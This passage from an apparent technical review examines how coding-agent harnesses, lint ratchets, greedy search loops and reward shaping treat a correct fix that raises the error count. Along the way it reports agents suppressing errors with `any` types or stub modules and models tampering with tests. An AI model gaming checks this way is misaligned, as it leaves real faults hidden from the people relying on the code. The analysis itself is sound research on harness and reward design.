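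*Termination Lag* (2026) tracks whether an agent's solution is correct after each edit, including whether the agent later breaks a correct one. In the runs that reached a correct solution, the first edit was already correct in 38 to 82% of cases, depending on the setup. Once the solution was correct, agents spent most of their remaining steps checking it, and further edits to the program usually made up 2 to 6% of steps. This suggests agents mostly leave a finished solution alone. The decision is harder after a revealing fix, because the repair is correct but the task is unfinished and the output looks worse than before.

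*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) labels each edit by the kind of error that followed, such as a syntax or import error. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates, at each step, the chance that the run will still succeed. Neither measure would show the error count rising from five to 40.

It would not be difficult to test directly whether the faults exposed by a correct repair lead agents to undo it or stub out code. Researchers could plant the same blocking fault in two copies of a program, with a known number of masked faults behind it in one copy and none in the other. If agents undid the repair or stubbed out code more often in the copy with masked faults, the exposed faults would be the likely reason. Varying the number of masked faults would then show whether the size of the jump in the error count mattered.

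### Why agents might suppress errors

Agents may take these shortcuts because training rewarded them for visible progress and so taught them to avoid anything that raises the error count. None of these studies tests that explanation, because they compared finished agents and did not train the same model under different rewards. Other researchers have recorded models tampering with tests during training, but that doesn't establish why an agent in a TypeScript project wrote `any`.

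Agents may instead have learned the `any` shortcut from human code in their training data, which would contain many examples of it. But it is harder to see why imitation would make them use it nine times as often as people do. That could happen if the training data was more loosely typed than the 269 human pull requests in the study, as tutorials and projects partway through converting from JavaScript might well be.

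Agents may also use `any` because they don't know the correct type. Zhao and colleagues attributed 24% of decisive mistakes in their failed runs to missing knowledge of a subject or tool. An agent without that knowledge might choose `any` even if nobody had rewarded it for reducing the error count.

Time limits could also lead agents to take shortcuts, since suppressing an error with one line is quicker than repairing it. Agents in RepoClean had 60 minutes per task, and this limit ended 76% of the unresolved runs by Qwen3.8-27B and 62% of those by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. But GPT-6 Astra submitted an answer in all 154 of its unresolved runs, so lack of time can't explain its failures. Yuan and colleagues did not vary the limit, and the time pressure on the agents that wrote the TypeScript pull requests is unknown.

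There is better evidence for the effect of instructions. On 40 of the RepoClean tasks, Yuan and colleagues replaced the request to clean up obsolete code with a general request to repair the program. The share of obsolete code that three models removed fell by 28 to 37 percentage points, while the share of failing tests they repaired changed much less. The models, code and time limit were the same, so the wording alone made agents leave more of the underlying problem in place. This fits the stubbing in the Bun port, which followed an instruction to make the code compile.

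In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that when agents faced obstacles they could not remove, giving them a tool for requesting human help cut the share of runs that used up their whole budget from 34.0% to 6.7%.

Lee and colleagues did not examine what users had told the agents about type safety. Some users may have asked only for code that builds, so `any` met their request. Training could still contribute to the use of `any`, because it influences how a model interprets a vague request. To separate the effect of training from that of the instructions, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different rewards and give them the same instructions.

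## Tools that restrict worsening edits: SWE-agent, RustAssistant and Cursor

An agent can lose a correct repair because the harness controls which changes are kept. Some harnesses compare the errors before and after a change and reject the change if the code looks worse, regardless of what the model learned in training. SWE-agent, a research system from 2024, applied such a rule to every edit. RustAssistant, from 2023, applied one to a series of edits aimed at a single error, and the company Cursor applied one to every commit.

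### SWE-agent's edit check

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that language models need different software tools from people. Their system gave a model a few simple commands for searching, viewing and editing code, alongside the ordinary command line. They tested it on SWE-bench, a set of real issues from Python projects, mainly with GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. An issue counts as resolved if the project's tests pass after the model's changes.

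The edit command replaced a range of lines in the open file. The harness then ran the linter flake8 on that file with only eight error codes enabled, covering syntax errors, bad indentation, undefined names, repeated argument names and files that flake8 could not read. If flake8 printed anything, the harness undid the edit and showed the model the errors, the edited code and the original code.

Yang and colleagues tried shorter versions of this message during development. Without the error, the model could misdiagnose its mistake. Without the rejected code, it sent the same edit again more often. Without the original code, it had to rely on a copy from several turns earlier and sometimes used the wrong one.

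They also tested the system with parts removed, using 300 of the SWE-bench tasks. The full system resolved 18.0% of them. With the same edit command but no check, it resolved 15.0%. With no edit command, the model had to rewrite whole files or use command-line text tools, and it resolved 10.3%. The check therefore added nine resolved tasks, and the edit command another 14. Nine tasks is a modest gain, though average scores varied little from run to run.

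The gain probably came from stopping a common failure, in which a model introduced a syntax error and then edited the same lines over and over. The check didn't eliminate such loops. On the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks, 51.7% of runs had at least one rejected edit. An attempt to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time once one edit had failed. Rejection may not have caused that drop, since difficult edits are more likely to fail repeatedly. Still, chains of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the unresolved tasks in the smaller set.

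### Edits the check rejects

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the check forces some edits to be made in a particular order. In one run, the model deleted the parameter `orientation_strategy` from the first lines of a function whose body still used it. Flake8 reported the name as undefined in two places, and the harness restored the parameter. To remove it, the model had to delete the uses first or make the whole change in one edit. It could not use a single edit because the file viewer could not show the entire function at once.

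That deletion was not a revealing fix, because the edit itself left the name undefined. But the same rule can reject a revealing fix, as a short example shows:

```python
def charge(order)
    amount = order.total * rate
    return round(amount, places)
```

The first line lacks a colon, and nothing in the file defines `rate` or `places`. Flake8 can't look for undefined names until it can parse the file, so it reports only the syntax error. Adding the colon is correct, but it replaces one error with two, and SWE-agent's check would undo it. The rejection message would at least list the two undefined names, so the model would waste only one turn before it could define both and add the colon in a single edit. If a long file had 40 undefined names, that single edit would be much harder to get right.

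Such cases were probably rare in the experiments, because Yang and colleagues had verified that the projects' code started out with valid syntax. The check also looked at only one file at a time and did not follow imports, so it would have accepted the correct fix in the `billing` project. An agent would rename the file from the command line, and the eight error codes do not cover any of the 40 wrong calls. A check of the whole project would have caught more mistakes, but it would also have blocked more fixes that reveal errors.

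### Later versions of SWE-agent

A guide to the project's code by Phung (2026), also titled *SWE-agent*, describes a less strict check. The harness runs flake8 before and after the edit and ignores errors that were already there, even if their line numbers have changed. It undoes the edit only if flake8 reports a new error. This lets an agent work in a file that already contains errors, but the harness would still undo the edit that adds the missing colon, because neither undefined name was in the earlier report. The model could avoid this by defining the two names elsewhere in the file while the syntax error was still in place, and then adding the colon.

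According to Phung, this tool still ships with SWE-agent, but the default settings have left it out since version 1.0. The defaults use an edit tool designed by Anthropic, the command line, and a review step before the agent submits its work. The SWE-agent team writes on its project page that most development has moved to mini-swe-agent, a simpler successor that performs as well.

SWE-agent's successor, *mini-swe-agent*, has no tools except the command line, so no linter blocks the model's edits. In the description of version 2.3.0 (2026), its developers write that much of the special tooling from 2024 became unnecessary as models improved. They report a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people have checked are solvable. The models and tasks both differ from those in the 2024 experiment, so this score doesn't show how much the edit check would help or hurt now,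 but it does show that a capable model can do well without one. Anthropic took a similar approach with its agent for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving the model as much control as possible and only two tools, one for commands and one for edits.

Edit tools still reject some edits because of formatting errors. The baseline agent in *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's edit tool, which replaces a piece of text only if the model reproduces the old text exactly, so one wrong space makes the edit fail. With GPT-5, 93.4% of edits had no such formatting error, compared with 75.6% for Kimi K2 in a smaller test. These rejections don't depend on the error count, so the tool can't reject a repair for exposing old faults.

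Some coding agents run a checker after each edit, keep the edit whatever the result, and add the errors to the tool's reply. The harness therefore doesn't block a correct fix that exposes more errors, but it leaves the response to the model, which may undo the fix.

### RustAssistant's error groups

RustAssistant, the tool in Deligiannis and Mehrotra's 2023 paper, lets the error count rise within limits. It repairs Rust projects that do not compile, using GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and works through two nested loops:

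1. Compile the project and list its errors.
2. Choose one error, save a copy of the project, and start an "error group" that contains only that error.
3. Choose an error from the group and send the model its message, with about 50 lines of code on either side of each place it mentions.
4. Get one or more proposed repairs from the model. If there are several, try each and choose the one that leaves the fewest errors.
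5. Apply the repair and compile again. The group now consists of the errors that were not on the last full list.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the group is empty. If the tool gives up first, restore the saved copy.
7. List all the project's errors again and return to step 2.

The tool has to rebuild the full list in step 7 because repairing one group can remove or change other errors. It gives up on a group if the group has contained 100 unique errors over its lifetime, a default that users can change, or if a round of repair leaves the group's set of errors unchanged. It does not retry an error it has given up on, and it works through no more groups than there were errors at the start.

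Deligiannis and Mehrotra tested the groups on 182 commits from widely used Rust packages, with 925 compiler errors in total. With GPT-3.5 and one proposal per prompt, the tool fixed 44.8% of the errors with groups and 5.0% without them. Without groups, the tool picked errors at random from a single pool. It could get stuck on one the model couldn't fix, while the changes and the resulting errors multiplied. Groups let it restore the earlier code and move on.

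With five proposals per prompt, the tool fixed 55.0% of errors with groups and 13.9% without them. But removing the groups reduced the number of commits it repaired completely only from 65 to 59. This suggests that the groups helped mostly by limiting the damage in projects the tool could not fully repair.

### The billing repair in RustAssistant

RustAssistant edits the contents of source files, so it could not rename one. But in a Rust version of the `billing` project, editing a single line could point the compiler to the misnamed file. The full list would start with five import errors. The tool would pick one, the model would correct the line, and the next compilation would report 40 new errors. All 40 would enter the group because none of them was on the full list.

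If the 40 errors are all different, the group has now contained 41 unique errors, well under the cap, so the tool continues. Four more repairs clear ten errors each. The first repair also removed the other four import errors, so when the tool lists the project's errors again, it finds none and doesn't need a second group.

If the same correction instead exposes 200 different errors, the group immediately exceeds the limit of 100 and the tool restores the saved copy. This undoes the correct repair and brings back the five import errors. The tool then moves on to the second import error, where the same correction would fail in the same way. It stops after at most five attempts, with the project as it was at the start. The 16,000 errors in the Bun port are 160 times the default limit.

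The cap counts only unique errors. RustAssistant ignores line numbers when it matches errors, so 200 wrong calls that all produced the same message in five files would count as five errors and fit easily under the cap. However, counting this way makes the tool more likely to discard a correct fix under its other rule, which is to give up when the set of unique errors has not changed. Suppose a file contains ten identical wrong calls and the model repairs one of them, perhaps because the others are outside the lines it was shown. The set stays the same, so RustAssistant gives up and restores the copy it saved before the group began, losing the correct first repair and everything after it.

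Choosing between proposals is a bigger obstacle to a revealing fix than the cap. In the `billing` project, the correct repair leaves 40 errors, an edit that achieves nothing leaves five, and a stub leaves none, so a tool that prefers the fewest errors would rank the correct repair last. If the correct repair is the only proposal for a prompt, the tool accepts it. Optimisation loops that keep only improvements apply a similar preference at every step.

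Asking for several proposals worked well on ordinary errors. GPT-4 completely repaired 54.4% of the 182 commits with one proposal per prompt and 73.6% with five, though some of that gain may come from having more attempts. The commits averaged about five errors each, so probably few of them had a single fault hiding dozens more errors. Deligiannis and Mehrotra also inspected the 134 commits that GPT-4 had repaired. In nine of them, at least one repair changed how the program behaved even though the compiler accepted it, and a few of those repairs were plainly wrong, for example because the model had removed code.

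They also examined failures in smaller programs and found that models sometimes proposed a fix and undid it in the next round, until the tool gave up. It is unclear whether any of the discarded fixes were correct. In other cases, the model made a correct partial repair but did not make the other changes the program needed.

### Cursor's commit rule

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried a stricter rule on a much larger project. *Towards self-driving codebases*, by Wilson Lin (February 2026), describes a harness that had thousands of agents build an experimental web browser. Planning agents divided the work into tasks. Each worker took one task, edited its own copy of the code and reported to the planner that had requested the task. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits an hour.

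For a time, Cursor required the code to be fully correct before every commit. Lin reports that this caused major slowdowns, because one typo or changed interface could stop the whole system. Workers left their own tasks to fix unrelated problems, and many interfered with each other by trying to fix the same problem at once.

The team then allowed commits with some errors. A worker could leave an unrelated error for another agent and continue with its own task. Lin writes that the error rate stayed small and steady, although the code was rarely completely clean. He suggests adding a "green" branch for releases, where an agent would regularly take a snapshot of the code and repair any remaining errors.

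In the `billing` project, the strict rule would have prevented a worker from committing the rename until someone had corrected all 40 wrong calls. Since the project already had five errors, the rule would have stopped everyone else from committing too. Under the looser rule, the worker could commit the rename immediately, and a planner could turn the 40 errors into separate tasks, like the error queue in the Bun port.

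In a later run, Cursor's agents split the browser from one large unit into many crates, the same kind of reorganisation that exposed the errors in Bun. Lin says that the repository was heavily broken at that point and that the agents brought it close to working code within a few days. The agents also spent far less time waiting for the compiler in this run, and throughput was several times higher.

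Cursor reported these observations itself and gave no error counts or measured comparison of the two commit rules. Reorganising the code could have caused many of the errors in the later run, so the recovery from them isn't specifically evidence about masked errors. Cursor had also changed the instructions for that run, including which outside libraries the agents could use.

Strictness may not have been the only cause of the earlier slowdown either. Cursor had made a single agent check and combine everyone's work, but with hundreds of workers that agent became a bottleneck, and the company removed it. A strict rule might slow a project with five agents less, because any one error would hold up fewer commits.

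### Lint ratchets, baselines and branches

Human programmers had the same problem well before coding agents existed. A team that turns on a new linter in an old project may get thousands of reports. It can't fix them all at once, and requiring zero errors would block all other work. A common compromise is a lint ratchet, where the team records the current count and rejects any change that raises it. When someone lowers the count, the new count becomes the limit.

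A ratchet stops a project from gradually getting worse, and a machine can enforce it without judging individual changes, which is useful when agents produce more changes than people can review. But a ratchet treats a revealing fix as a regression. In the `billing` project, the limit is five and the rename produces 40 errors, so the ratchet rejects the rename. The stub produces none, so the ratchet accepts it and lowers the limit to zero. Replacing the stub with the real module would then raise the count from zero to 40, and the ratchet would reject that too, making the suppression harder to reverse.

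A plain error count also misses a change that fixes three errors and introduces three others, because the total stays the same. A baseline file avoids this by listing each known error, so that the check fails only on errors that aren't on the list. The newer version of SWE-agent's check in effect makes a temporary baseline before every edit. RustAssistant also subtracts a list of known errors, but it tries to fix the remaining ones within the group instead of immediately rejecting the change.

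A baseline file does not automatically allow the `billing` rename, because the 40 errors that the rename exposes are not on the list. Someone has to add these 40 wrong calls in the same change, which also takes the five import errors off the list. Later repairs remove the 40 entries. Each entry suppresses an error, but the fault stays on record, where anyone can find and count it.

An agent that could freely update the baseline could also hide regressions, since it could pass the check after any change. It would be safer to have the agent submit the rename and the new entries with no other edits. A reviewer could then ask whether the earlier check had been able to reach the failing lines. That is manageable for 40 entries, but with 16,000 the reviewer would have to group them by message and look at samples.

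The rules compare as follows when an agent tries either the rename or the stub:

| Rule | Rename that exposes 40 errors | Stub that accepts every call |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent's edit check | Accepts it, because the check does not cover these errors | Accepts it |
| RustAssistant, one proposal | Accepts it and works through the 40 errors | Accepts it |
| RustAssistant, several proposals | Rejects it if another proposal leaves fewer errors | Prefers it |
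| Cursor's strict commit rule | Accepts it only with all 40 repairs | Accepts it unless a test fails |
| Lint ratchet | Rejects it | Accepts it and lowers the limit to zero |
| Baseline file | Rejects it until someone lists the 40 errors | Accepts it |

None of these rules would catch the stub by counting compiler or linter errors. To keep the real billing code, a team needs a test that uses it, or a reviewer who looks for stubs, as in the Bun port.

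An agent can do the rename on a separate branch without changing the ratchet. It makes all five repairs there, and the error count can rise to 40 and then fall to zero. The ratchet compares only the finished result with the main code, a drop from five errors to zero. This works like RustAssistant's error group, but without the cap of 100.

Until the branch is merged, the checker still can't detect wrong calls to `billing` in the main code, so other agents may add more of them, and those errors appear only after the merge. At the peak rate that Lin reports, the main code would gain 24,000 commits in a day. With Lin's proposed green branch, agents instead commit the revealing fix straight to the shared code, where everyone can see the errors it exposes, and only the release copy has to be clean.

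## Search loops that keep only improvements

SWE-agent and RustAssistant reject edits to stop an agent from damaging code. Other harnesses use a similar rule to search for better code. The harness measures the current version, a model proposes a change, and the harness measures the changed version. Keeping the change only if the measure improves immediately is called greedy acceptance, and a search that does this is called hill climbing. Hill climbing can end at a local optimum, a version that no small change improves, even if a much better version exists further away.

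### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, released a much-discussed version of this loop, *autoresearch*, in March 2026 (Karpathy, 2026). An agent tries to improve the code that trains a small language model. It may edit only one file, which contains the model and the training procedure. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes, then measures how many bits it needs, on average, to encode a byte of text it has not trained on. If the number falls, meaning the model predicts better, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version and tries something else. The fixed training time makes experiments comparable whatever the agent changed, and allows about 12 an hour.

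Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. The same 20 changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. The agent discarded about 97% of what it tried. Most of those changes were probably bad ideas, but the totals can't show whether some would have helped if followed by a second change. *Rehearse* (2026) gives pseudocode for a standard autoresearch loop, in which a failed change leaves the code as it was.

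A loop that keeps only improvements can make large gains. Tsypin, Deshchenya and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Optimizer*, had Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each spend 66 hours rewriting Sella, a program that finds the stable shape of a molecule. The agents tried to reduce how often Sella calculates the forces between atoms, the step that takes the most computation. The loop removed rejected edits from the code, but the agent kept a record of them and read it before proposing the next edit. On four sets of molecules not used in the search, Fable's version needed 40 to 73% as many force calculations as the original. Astra's version needed 78 to 93% on three of the sets and 119% on the fourth.

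Sella had been the most efficient of the 27 optimizer configurations the researchers tested, so these are large gains from a strong starting point. A comparison with a more tolerant rule would be needed to show whether greedy acceptance was the best choice.

### Greedy acceptance and simulated annealing

Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, made that comparison. The more tolerant rule was simulated annealing, a standard search method named after the slow cooling of metal. It accepts every improvement, and it accepts a worse version with this probability:

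```
P(accept) = exp((new score − old score) / T)
```

T is the temperature. When it is high, the search accepts most setbacks and can cross a bad region to reach a better one. The temperature falls as the search goes on, until the rule is practically greedy.

Li used Claude Opus 4.6 to propose changes in four tasks, with three runs per setting. In one task, the model wrote rules for telling malignant breast tumours from benign ones. In the others, it chose settings for training an image classifier, adapting a small language model, and predicting incomes from census data. Li tested greedy acceptance on all four tasks but annealing only on the tumour and census tasks.

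The tumour rules started at 86.0% accuracy. On average, they reached 95.9% after 3.3 rounds with greedy acceptance and 94.1% after 6.7 rounds with annealing. Li set the starting temperature at 0.054 so that a version that got one more of the 114 validation cases wrong had an 85% chance of acceptance in the first round. The temperature then fell by 30% a round, cutting that chance to about 51% by the fifth.

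The gap in accuracy is about two of the 114 tumours in the final test, and it is no larger than the typical spread among the annealing runs. Three runs of each method are therefore too few to show that greedy acceptance gave better rules. The evidence that annealing didn't help is stronger. In the census task, both methods scored 0.931 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but annealing needed about 28 evaluations, compared with 13 for greedy acceptance. Part of that difference arose because annealing always ran for ten rounds, while the greedy runs could stop early.

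Li's explanation is that a search with a well-informed proposer rarely has to accept a worse result to reach a better one. Classical annealing assumes random proposals from the whole range of possible settings, whereas a language model proposes settings from the narrow region that people normally consider sensible. If that region has only one peak, a greedy search will find it, and accepting setbacks wastes time. Two results fit this explanation: the first round brought most of the improvement in every task, and two of the three image-classifier runs ended with the same 16 settings.

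But searching a narrow region can also miss good solutions. In the census task, the classical optimizer CMA-ES found an unusual combination of settings that none of the agents tried. It scored 0.9317, the same as the best greedy run, so the agents lost little by missing it. Li accepts that annealing may still help where the model knows less or the search landscape is rougher.

One of the greedy runs also shows that the choice of measure can determine whether a change is kept. The model had 11 rules that classified every training example correctly, and it cut them to nine. Accuracy fell to 98.2% on the training examples but rose from 95.6% to 97.4% on the validation cases. The harness kept the change because it used validation accuracy. If it had used training accuracy, the same greedy search would have rejected the change.

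### Where greedy search loses

In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) studied models that could not rely on knowing the problem. In the part on greedy search, three open-weight models had 50 guesses each to find the lowest point of a hidden mathematical function. Each model saw only the allowed range and the results of its earlier guesses.

These models stayed close to the best point so far, even though no harness forced them to and they could guess anywhere. In one test, the researchers gave each model ten random points and asked for five more. The next guess was always closer to the best of the ten than to the most recent one. Telling the models to act as Bayesian optimizers, which deliberately try uncertain regions, made no difference.

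The researchers compared the models with CMA-ES, which keeps a cloud of likely points, moving and reshaping it as results come in. The models beat CMA-ES 82 to 18 on average on 100 functions with many local minima, because settling into almost any nearby minimum was good enough. They lost 40 to 60 on 100 problems based on physical systems, where the best solution was isolated, and 13 to 35 on 48 standard test problems in five dimensions.

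The models had searched about 22% of the space in the physical problems, while CMA-ES had searched 71%. But wider search isn't enough by itself. When the researchers put the models inside a tree search that covered 96% of the space, the result was slightly worse than what the models achieved alone.

The same study found a similar pattern in code for graphics processors. When the models tuned numerical parameters such as block sizes, they tried a much narrower range of values than a classical tuner did and produced slower code.

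These findings are compatible with Li's. Opus 4.6 could see what it was tuning and had presumably been trained on many similar cases, so its first guess was close to a good answer. Redko and colleagues hid the problem from the models, which then refined whatever they happened to find. In both studies the model searched a narrow region, which works well when the model has the information to start in the right one.

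### Why a revealing fix is a different problem

In a tuning task, each proposal is a complete alternative. A model can move from any learning rate to any other in one step. A bad guess uses up one trial, and the next guess doesn't have to build on it.

The repairs in the `billing` project do build on each other. A greedy harness that measures after every change would undo the rename because it raises the error count from five to 40, and the agent would never get to make the other four changes. The agent may have known the right repair all along, since a revealing fix, unlike an isolated optimum, can be easy to find.

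In planning research, Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls a set of subgoals serializable if a solver can achieve them in some order without undoing any it has already achieved. Rubik's cube is his example of a problem whose natural subgoals are non-serializable. A solver can put some of the small pieces in place but then has to move them again to place the rest, as every published solution that Korf knew of did.

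Korf also checked whether a score could guide a solver through the cube. He used the 2×2×2 version, whose 3,674,160 positions are few enough for a computer to find each one's true distance from the solution. The average distance is 8.76 moves and the maximum is 11. He tried four plausible measures of progress, such as the number of pieces in the right place, and none tracked the true distance. Positions with nearly perfect scores were further from the solution than the average position. A greedy solver that relied on such a score would often reject moves needed to reach the solution.

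The error count is misleading in a similar way in the `billing` project. The subgoal for each place in the code is that the checker reports no error there. Before the rename, the 40 wrong calls seem to meet this subgoal because the checker can't examine them. After the rename, the checker reports errors at these calls. The code now has fewer faults, but no tool reports the number of faults. Similarly, Korf points out that a cube solver could always aim to get one move closer to the solution, but nobody knows how to measure that distance without an exhaustive search.

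The comparison to the cube is limited because the `billing` repair is serializable in the strict sense. An agent could correct the 40 calls first, while the checker still can't detect them, and rename the file last. The count would stay at five and then drop to zero. No comparable order is known for the cube. To repair `billing` in this order, though, the agent would have to find all 40 wrong calls by reading the code, and a harness that accepts only changes that lower the count would reject those corrections too. An agent that needs the checker's messages to find the wrong calls has to pass through the state with 40 errors.

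### Accepting a worse version for a while

Simulated annealing can accept such a step, but only at a temperature high enough to let through many bad edits too. If the score is the negative of the error count, the rename lowers it by 35, and the temperature has to be about 50 for an even chance of accepting it. At that temperature the harness also accepts 90% of edits that introduce five new errors. For a jump of 16,000 errors, as in the Bun port, the temperature would have to be about 23,000, and the harness would accept almost anything. The acceptance formula uses only the size of the setback, so it treats a fix that reveals errors the same as a regression of equal size.

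Once the harness has accepted the rename, each of the four remaining repairs lowers the count, so it accepts them at any temperature. It would also accept an edit that reversed the rename, since that would lower the count from 40 errors back to five. Whether the rename survives therefore depends on what the model proposes next.

Another approach is to keep more than one version. *AdaEvolve* (2026) describes a system that stores programs in an archive and picks one for the model to change. When progress stalls, it picks at random more often, up to 70% of the time, instead of favouring the best programs. A program with a poor score can therefore become the starting point for a better one. The system beat open-source alternatives on 185 optimization problems. Some of those alternatives also keep populations of programs, so the results don't isolate the value of keeping low-scoring ones.

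A search that picks at random from an archive of ten programs would have about a 7% chance per step of choosing the renamed version of `billing` to work on next. It would face similar odds for each of the versions with 30, 20 and 10 errors, because they all still score worse than the original. Annealing would need only one unlikely step, accepting the rename, because each later version has fewer errors than the one before it.

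The search method can also change. In *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026), an outer loop had a model write new search mechanisms for an autoresearch loop while that loop ran. The average gain was about five times that of the ordinary loop, though it varied a lot between runs. This suggests that the ordinary loop misses improvements, but it doesn't show that the loop misses them because it keeps only changes that improve the result.

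### Putting the whole repair into one proposal

Korf's solver for the cube treats a fixed sequence of moves, called a macro-operator or macro, as a single move. Partway through, a macro may disturb pieces that were already in place, but by the end it has put them back and placed one more. Every macro therefore makes progress, even though not every twist does. For the full cube, Korf's program needed a table of 238 macros, none longer than 14 moves, and solved a scrambled cube in about 86 moves on average. In an earlier paper, *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik’s Cube* (Korf, 1982), he described macros as a way to jump between local maxima of the score.

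*Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) states the general result that, for a certain class of problems, suitable macros make non-serializable subgoals serializable. *Regression Planning Networks* (2019) uses the term "block" for subgoals that a solver has to complete together.

The rename and the 40 corrections form a block of this kind for a greedy harness. If the agent submits them as one proposal, the harness checks only the finished result, as a lint ratchet does with a separate branch, and accepts it. If the agent leaves out the last ten corrections, the error count rises from five to ten and the harness rejects the whole proposal, including 30 good corrections. The dip disappears only when the proposal is nearly complete. Autoresearch would permit a proposal this large, since Karpathy limits the training time and which file the agent can edit, but not the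 size of an edit.

Bundling is harder for the agent than making one change at a time, because it has to find the 40 wrong calls before the harness evaluates the proposal. That is manageable on a separate branch, where the agent can run the checker as often as it likes, but much harder if the harness checks every edit, as SWE-agent's did. Korf's program could compute its table once, in about 15 minutes on a 1982 computer, and use it on any scrambled cube. The agent can't look up a code repair this way, because the right bundle depends on the project.

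The agent then has to carry on when the branch shows 40 errors. Bundling moves that decision from the harness to the model. The models in Redko and colleagues' experiments kept returning to the best result so far, which would be a mistake here. But those models were guessing at hidden functions, while a coding agent can read the error messages and see that they concern code the checker had not reached before.

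Some evidence suggests that models can plan a bundle of changes. In all three runs of Li's language-model task, the second-round proposal raised a setting that makes training more aggressive and strengthened two others that counteract overfitting. Accuracy on the validation set rose by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. The first change might have failed on its own, but Li did not test the parts separately.

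Large proposals are also harder to learn from. When Li let a second model, OpenAI's Codex, decide the changes in the census task, Codex tended to change many settings at once, which made it hard to tell which ones had helped. Its average score was slightly lower. In a code repair, bundling several edits could also hide a regression, as it did in some of the RepoClean runs.

Bundling also doesn't stop a greedy harness from accepting the stub. Tsypin and colleagues faced a similar shortcut, in which an optimizer could save force calculations by stopping before it found the stable shape. Their harness rejected any version that, on average, lowered the molecules' energy less than Sella did, however many calculations it saved. For `billing`, a test that the program produces a correct invoice would serve the same purpose. The rename alone would also fail this test if the invoice depended on one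 of the wrong calls, which gives the agent another reason to finish the repair before submitting it.

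## One repair scored under six reward rules

Whether a progress reward punishes a revealing fix depends on how the reward is calculated. The `billing` repair is small enough to score by hand. On the honest path, the rename raises the error count from 5 to 40, and four batches of corrections then lower it to 30, 20, 10 and 0. On the suppression path, the stub takes the count from 5 to 0.

The discounted totals below use γ = 0.9 and are calculated from the start of the run, so the reward for the first change counts in full.

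### Rewarding only the result

Suppose the agent's only reward is 1 for passing the final check. The jump to 40 errors then doesn't lower its score. If the final check only counts errors, the stub also passes, and both paths score 1 without discounting. With γ = 0.9, the honest path scores 0.9⁴ = 0.656 because its reward comes with the fifth change, while the stub still scores 1. Discounting penalizes length, so any five-step repair would lose the same amount, whether or not it revealed errors.

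If a test catches the stub, the stub scores 0 and the honest path wins with or without discounting.

An outcome reward gives the agent little to learn from. An agent that renames the file, corrects 30 of the 40 calls and then runs out of time scores 0, the same as an agent that did nothing. Designers therefore often add progress rewards, a practice known as reward shaping.

### Rewarding each change in the count

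The simplest progress reward is the old count minus the new one. The rename earns 5 − 40 = −35, and each of the four batches earns 10. Without discounting, the intermediate counts cancel:

```
(5 − 40) + (40 − 30) + (30 − 20) + (20 − 10) + (10 − 0) = 5
```

The stub also earns 5, because only the first and last error counts affect the total. A repair that went from five errors to 16,000 and then to zero would earn the same.

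Discounting breaks the cancellation:

```
−35 + 0.9×10 + 0.81×10 + 0.729×10 + 0.6561×10 = −4.05
```

The penalty for the rename comes immediately and counts in full, while the later rewards that should offset it are discounted. The correct repair now scores worse than the stub, which still earns 5, and worse than leaving all five errors alone, which earns 0. A larger jump in errors would lower the total further, to about −85 if the rename exposed 400 errors and each batch cleared 100.

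A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the problem. The honest path scores 4.01 at γ = 0.99, but below about γ = 0.947 it scores less than doing nothing.

A final test that catches the stub may not fix this. Suppose training adds the progress reward to an outcome reward of 1, and the stub fails the test. The honest repair then totals −4.05 + 0.656 = −3.39 and the stub totals 5, so the agent would score higher by submitting the failing stub. The outcome reward would have to exceed 13.8 for the honest repair to score higher.

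In an experiment outside programming, models learned this kind of short-sightedness from their rewards. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) trained small models to identify a hidden answer by paying for clues from various tools. The researchers could calculate the best strategy exactly. One progress reward measured the immediate improvement in the model's information, and a separate discount set how much later improvements counted towards an earlier choice.

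With that discount at 0, the models chose clues much like a rule based only on the next step. As Wu and colleagues raised it, the models shifted towards the best strategy, with the changeover between 0.50 and 0.70. Above a threshold somewhere between 0.90 and 0.95, the reward no longer favoured wrong choices in any test situation, and the models' choices barely changed.

Unlike the studies of coding agents, this comparison was controlled, since the models differed only in their rewards. But the tasks were small and artificial, and the thresholds are specific to them. In the `billing` example, rewarding the plain change in the error count favours the stub at every discount factor below 1.

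### Potential-based shaping

A small correction restores the cancellation. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start by giving every state of the task a score, Φ, which they call its potential. A state here is the code as it stands at a given moment. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it earns this extra reward:

```
F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

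If the score is the negative of the error count, the extra reward is the old count minus 0.9 times the new count. The rename earns 5 − 36 = −31. The four batches earn 13, 12, 11 and 10. After discounting, the total is

```
−31 + 11.70 + 9.72 + 8.02 + 6.56 = 5
```

and the stub earns 5 − 0 = 5. Compared with the plain change in the count, the formula pays the agent an extra tenth of the new count after each change. That exactly makes up for the delay before the later rewards arrive.

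Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward leaves a task's best policies unchanged, whatever the scores are. For a run that ends after N steps, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the total by writing out the sum:

```
  [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)]
+ γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)]
+ γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]
+ ...
+ γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N−1)]

= γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)
```

Every score between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. The agent's choices can't affect Φ(s₀), the score of the starting state. If the final state's score is zero, shaping adds the same amount to every run, so it can't change which policy has the highest average reward. In the `billing` example that amount is 5.

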